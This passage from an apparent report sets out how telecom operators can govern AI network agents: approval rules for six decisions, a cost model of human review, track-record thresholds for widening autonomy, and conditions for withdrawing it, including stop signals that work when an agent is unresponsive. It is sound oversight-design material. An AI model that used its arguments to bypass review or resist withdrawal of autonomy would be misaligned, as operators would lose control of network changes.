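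A decision's effect on emergency calls or security should be able to make human approval necessary by itself, even if the other risks are low. The same goes for a very large blast radius or an irreversible change.

### Six decisions

The table applies these factors to six common decisions. The suggested rules are judgements, and operators with different networks could reasonably choose others. Novelty and evidence vary by case, so they appear as conditions in the last column. A border routing policy defines which routes an operator accepts from other networks and announces to them.

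| Decision | Blast radius | Can the operator undo it? | Urgency | Emergency calls and security | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilting an antenna | One cell and its neighbours | Yes, within minutes | Usually low | Low risk unless it leaves a gap in coverage | No approval within a tested range, with automatic rollback |
| Putting a cell to sleep | Customers near one cell | Yes, if the cell wakes properly | Low | Severe risk if no other cell covers the area | No approval if recent data shows that another cell covers the area; otherwise, keep the cell on |
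| Rerouting traffic | From one link to a region | Usually, within minutes | High after a cable cut | High risk if the new route overloads | No approval for tested backup routes with enough capacity; approval for unfamiliar routes |
| Upgrading core software | Up to every customer | Not easily if the upgrade converts data | Usually low, except for urgent security fixes | High risk | Approval before the trial and before each larger stage |
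| Changing border routing policy | The whole network and sometimes others | Yes, but the effects may spread first | Usually low | High risk, and engineers may lose access | An agent can draft the change, but two people approve it |
| Blocking a customer's traffic | One customer, which could be a hospital | The block can end, but missed calls are lost | High during an attack | High risk whether or not the agent acts | A brief automatic block on strong evidence; approval to extend it or to block a critical customer |

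Smith and Palin are stricter about several of these decisions. Their agent can't change software images, routing policy or the access lists that operators often use to block traffic, and by default it needs approval to change a routing cost. These limits make sense for an agent that controls one router and can't tell whether other links have room for more traffic. A central controller can see the whole route, so the operator has more reason to let it use a tested backup without approval.

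Cui and colleagues would have a supervisor review traffic changes too, including their likely effect on other kinds of traffic. For a new route through a busy network, this review is worth the delay. For cable cuts, though, engineers can do most of the review in advance by approving a set of backup routes and the capacity each one needs.

Blocking a customer is the hardest case, because both acting and waiting can do harm. Attackers can forge the source of their traffic, which could trick an agent into disconnecting an innocent customer. To limit the damage, the agent could block the customer at once, but the block would expire after ten minutes unless a supervisor extended it. The customer would then be reconnected even if the supervisor missed the request.

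### When is a review worth its cost?

A simple model shows how these factors trade off against one another. It is only an illustration, and all the figures are invented. Review pays when:

p·h·L > (1 − p)·f·V + d·t + c

The left side is the average loss that a review prevents. It depends on the chance that a change is bad (p), the supervisor's hit rate (h) and the loss a bad change would cause (L). The right side is the average cost of the review. It depends on the supervisor's false rejection rate (f), the value of a good change (V), the cost of each minute of delay (d), the number of minutes (t) and the cost of the reviewer's time (c).

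Suppose a change to the core has a 1 per cent chance of causing a €2 million loss, and the supervisor catches half of bad changes:

Loss prevented: 0.01 × 0.5 × €2,000,000 = €10,000

Cost of review: (0.99 × 0.02 × €5,000) + (€200 × 15) + €50 ≈ €3,150

The table compares this review with one by a supervisor who catches only a tenth of bad changes, and with a review of a single antenna tilt:

| | Core change, good review | Core change, poor review | Antenna tilt |
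|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the change is bad, p | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Hit rate, h | 50% | 10% | 50% |
| Loss from a bad change, L | €2,000,000 | €2,000,000 | €500 |
| False rejection rate, f | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Value of a good change, V | €5,000 | €5,000 | €20 |
| Cost of delay per minute, d | €200 | €200 | €0.10 |
| Minutes of delay, t | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Reviewer's cost, c | €50 | €50 | €50 |
| **Average loss prevented** | **€10,000** | **€2,000** | **€2.50** |
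| **Average cost of review** | **€3,150** | **€3,150** | **€52** |
| **Does review pay?** | **Yes** | **No** | **No** |

In the core example, review is no longer worthwhile if the hit rate falls below about 16 per cent. An operator that has never tested its supervisors can't tell which of the first two columns applies to it.

Delay accounts for €3,000 of the €3,150. If the supervisor reviews the change during the day, before a planned installation at night, the delay costs nothing and the total falls to about €150, which makes even the poor review worthwhile. But during an outage that costs €1,000 a minute, a 15-minute wait costs €15,000, and even the good review costs more than it saves. Operators therefore have good reason to review planned work almost every time and to agree on urgent repairs in advance.

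For the antenna, even a perfect supervisor would prevent an average loss of only €5, a tenth of the cost of the reviewer's time, so reviewing each tilt would be wasteful. But if the agent wants to apply one new tilt rule to 5,000 cells, a mistake in the rule would affect them all. If the other costs grow in proportion, one review prevents an average loss of €12,500 and costs about €9,500, so a supervisor should review the rule.

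The model puts a price on every outcome, including failed emergency calls, which an operator may be unwilling or legally unable to treat as an ordinary cost. It also uses averages, so a 1 per cent chance of losing €2 million counts the same as a one-in-100,000 chance of losing €2 billion, even though the second loss could bankrupt the operator.

The formula also treats each review as separate, but every extra review leaves less attention for the rest and may lower the hit rate. It leaves out the practice that engineers get from reviewing and the chance to resubmit a good change that was wrongly rejected. Finally, it compares review only with doing nothing, when an automatic check or a slower roll-out might prevent the same loss for less money.

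### Widening autonomy by record

The result also depends on p, the chance of a bad change, which the operator usually doesn't know. In the core example with a good review, approval is no longer worthwhile when p falls below about 0.3 per cent. An agent's record can help the operator judge whether its changes meet that threshold.

The rule of three from agent testing also applies to live changes. After n independent changes without a failure, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which is 1 per cent after 300 changes and 0.1 per cent after 3,000. A single failure in 3,000 changes would raise the bound to about 0.16 per cent.

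To get below 0.3 per cent in the core example, the agent would need around 950 successful changes, which would take almost eight years at ten core changes a month. An agent that tilts antennas across a country might make that many in a day. Operators can therefore use an agent's track record to decide whether to give it more autonomy over small, frequent changes, but seldom over large, rare ones, which are the changes they most need to be sure about.

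The acceptable failure rate also depends on how often the agent acts. At 0.1 per cent, an agent that makes 10,000 changes a day would cause ten failures a day. That may be tolerable if each is a slightly wrong antenna tilt that the system soon reverses.

Several operators and technology companies recommend increasing autonomy gradually. NGMN suggests first running a level 4-capable system under close supervision, or on a small part of the network, and giving it more freedom as trust grows. Google's agents also start out needing human approval.

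During this period, the operator should count as failures any bad proposals that the supervisor rejects, changes that the supervisor has to correct, and changes that the system rolls back. If a supervisor rejects ten bad proposals and approves 300 good ones, every change made to the network succeeds, but the agent has made ten mistakes in 310 attempts. Leaving out those mistakes would make the agent look more reliable than it will be once the operator removes the safeguards that caught them.

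The changes also have to be reasonably independent. If the agent applies one template to 300 similar cells on the same night, the operator has tested the template once or twice, not 300 times. Changes spread over different places, equipment and traffic conditions are much better evidence. Some failures take time to appear. Telstra engineers switched on a timing card in October 2025, and it first caused an outage the following July.

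NGMN proposes giving each agent a trust score based on measures such as how often its changes succeed. A good score could earn the agent more responsibility. This is reasonable if the operator keeps separate records for different kinds of work. With one overall score, an agent could qualify to change the core network because it had successfully adjusted the tilt of thousands of antennas. NGMN acknowledges that the industry is still debating how to measure and certify trustworthiness.

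### What a good record doesn't cover

A track record applies only to the system that produced it. If the operator replaces the agent's language model, the new model may fail on different tasks, even if it is better on average. Smaller changes can also matter, as extended reasoning did in Liu and colleagues' tests. An agent that learns as it works can change without anyone installing a new version, and NGMN warns that such an agent may no longer pass a certification it passed earlier.

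The operator can still use the old record to test the new version, by giving it the same past cases and comparing its proposals with those that worked. This would catch many new errors before they reached customers. But past cases can't show how the live network would respond to a different proposal, so the new version still needs a supervised period.

Rare events are a problem even if the agent never changes. Suppose a dangerous combination of faults comes up once in every 10,000 changes. There is about a 74 per cent chance that 3,000 changes won't include it:

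(1 − 0.0001)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74

The agent's clean record would then contain no evidence of how it handles that combination. The 3/n rule still bounds the average failure rate under the old conditions, but a severe storm or a cyberattack can suddenly make a rare combination common. Simulations of storms and attacks can provide some of the missing evidence if engineers think to run them.

### Taking autonomy away

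An operator should set the conditions for withdrawing autonomy before it grants any, because people will be too busy to negotiate them during an outage. It should require human approval again for the affected work when the agent gets a new model, instructions or tools, when the agent makes a harmful change, or when the system has to roll back a larger share of the agent's changes. The operator can usually limit this to one kind of work, because an agent that misjudges traffic routes may still be good at adjusting antenna tilt.

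Under some conditions, an agent should switch immediately to read-only access, so that it keeps monitoring but can't change anything. Smith and Palin would stop all repairs if the agent loses contact with its AI model or can't tell anyone what it has done. They would also stop repairs while routers recalculate routes after a major fault, because another change could make the network less stable. Ma and colleagues want supervision systems to be able to tighten an agent's permissions as the state of the network changes.

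The agent can't be the only judge of when to stop. Ma and colleagues require stop signals to work even if the agent is unresponsive or stuck in a loop. NGMN would have a stop command trigger automatically when the agent crosses a red line. An orderly shutdown would follow, protecting the network and saving the logs.

Switching off all automation at once can also cause harm. If an operator does this after a storm knocks out power across a region, engineers may face thousands of small decisions, like the antenna adjustments that T-Mobile US's software made in a winter storm, while they are trying to restore major sites. It would be safer to keep a small set of well-tested actions running automatically within tight limits and send only the unusual decisions to people.

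A person who knows why an agent's autonomy was withdrawn should decide whether to restore it. After a failed repair, Smith and Palin's agent can't try the same remedy again until a person re-enables that remedy, or until the fault clears and later returns. The second condition is risky for intermittent faults, because the agent could repeat its mistake each time the fault returns. An operator could address this risk by requiring a person's permission whenever the earlier attempt made things worse.
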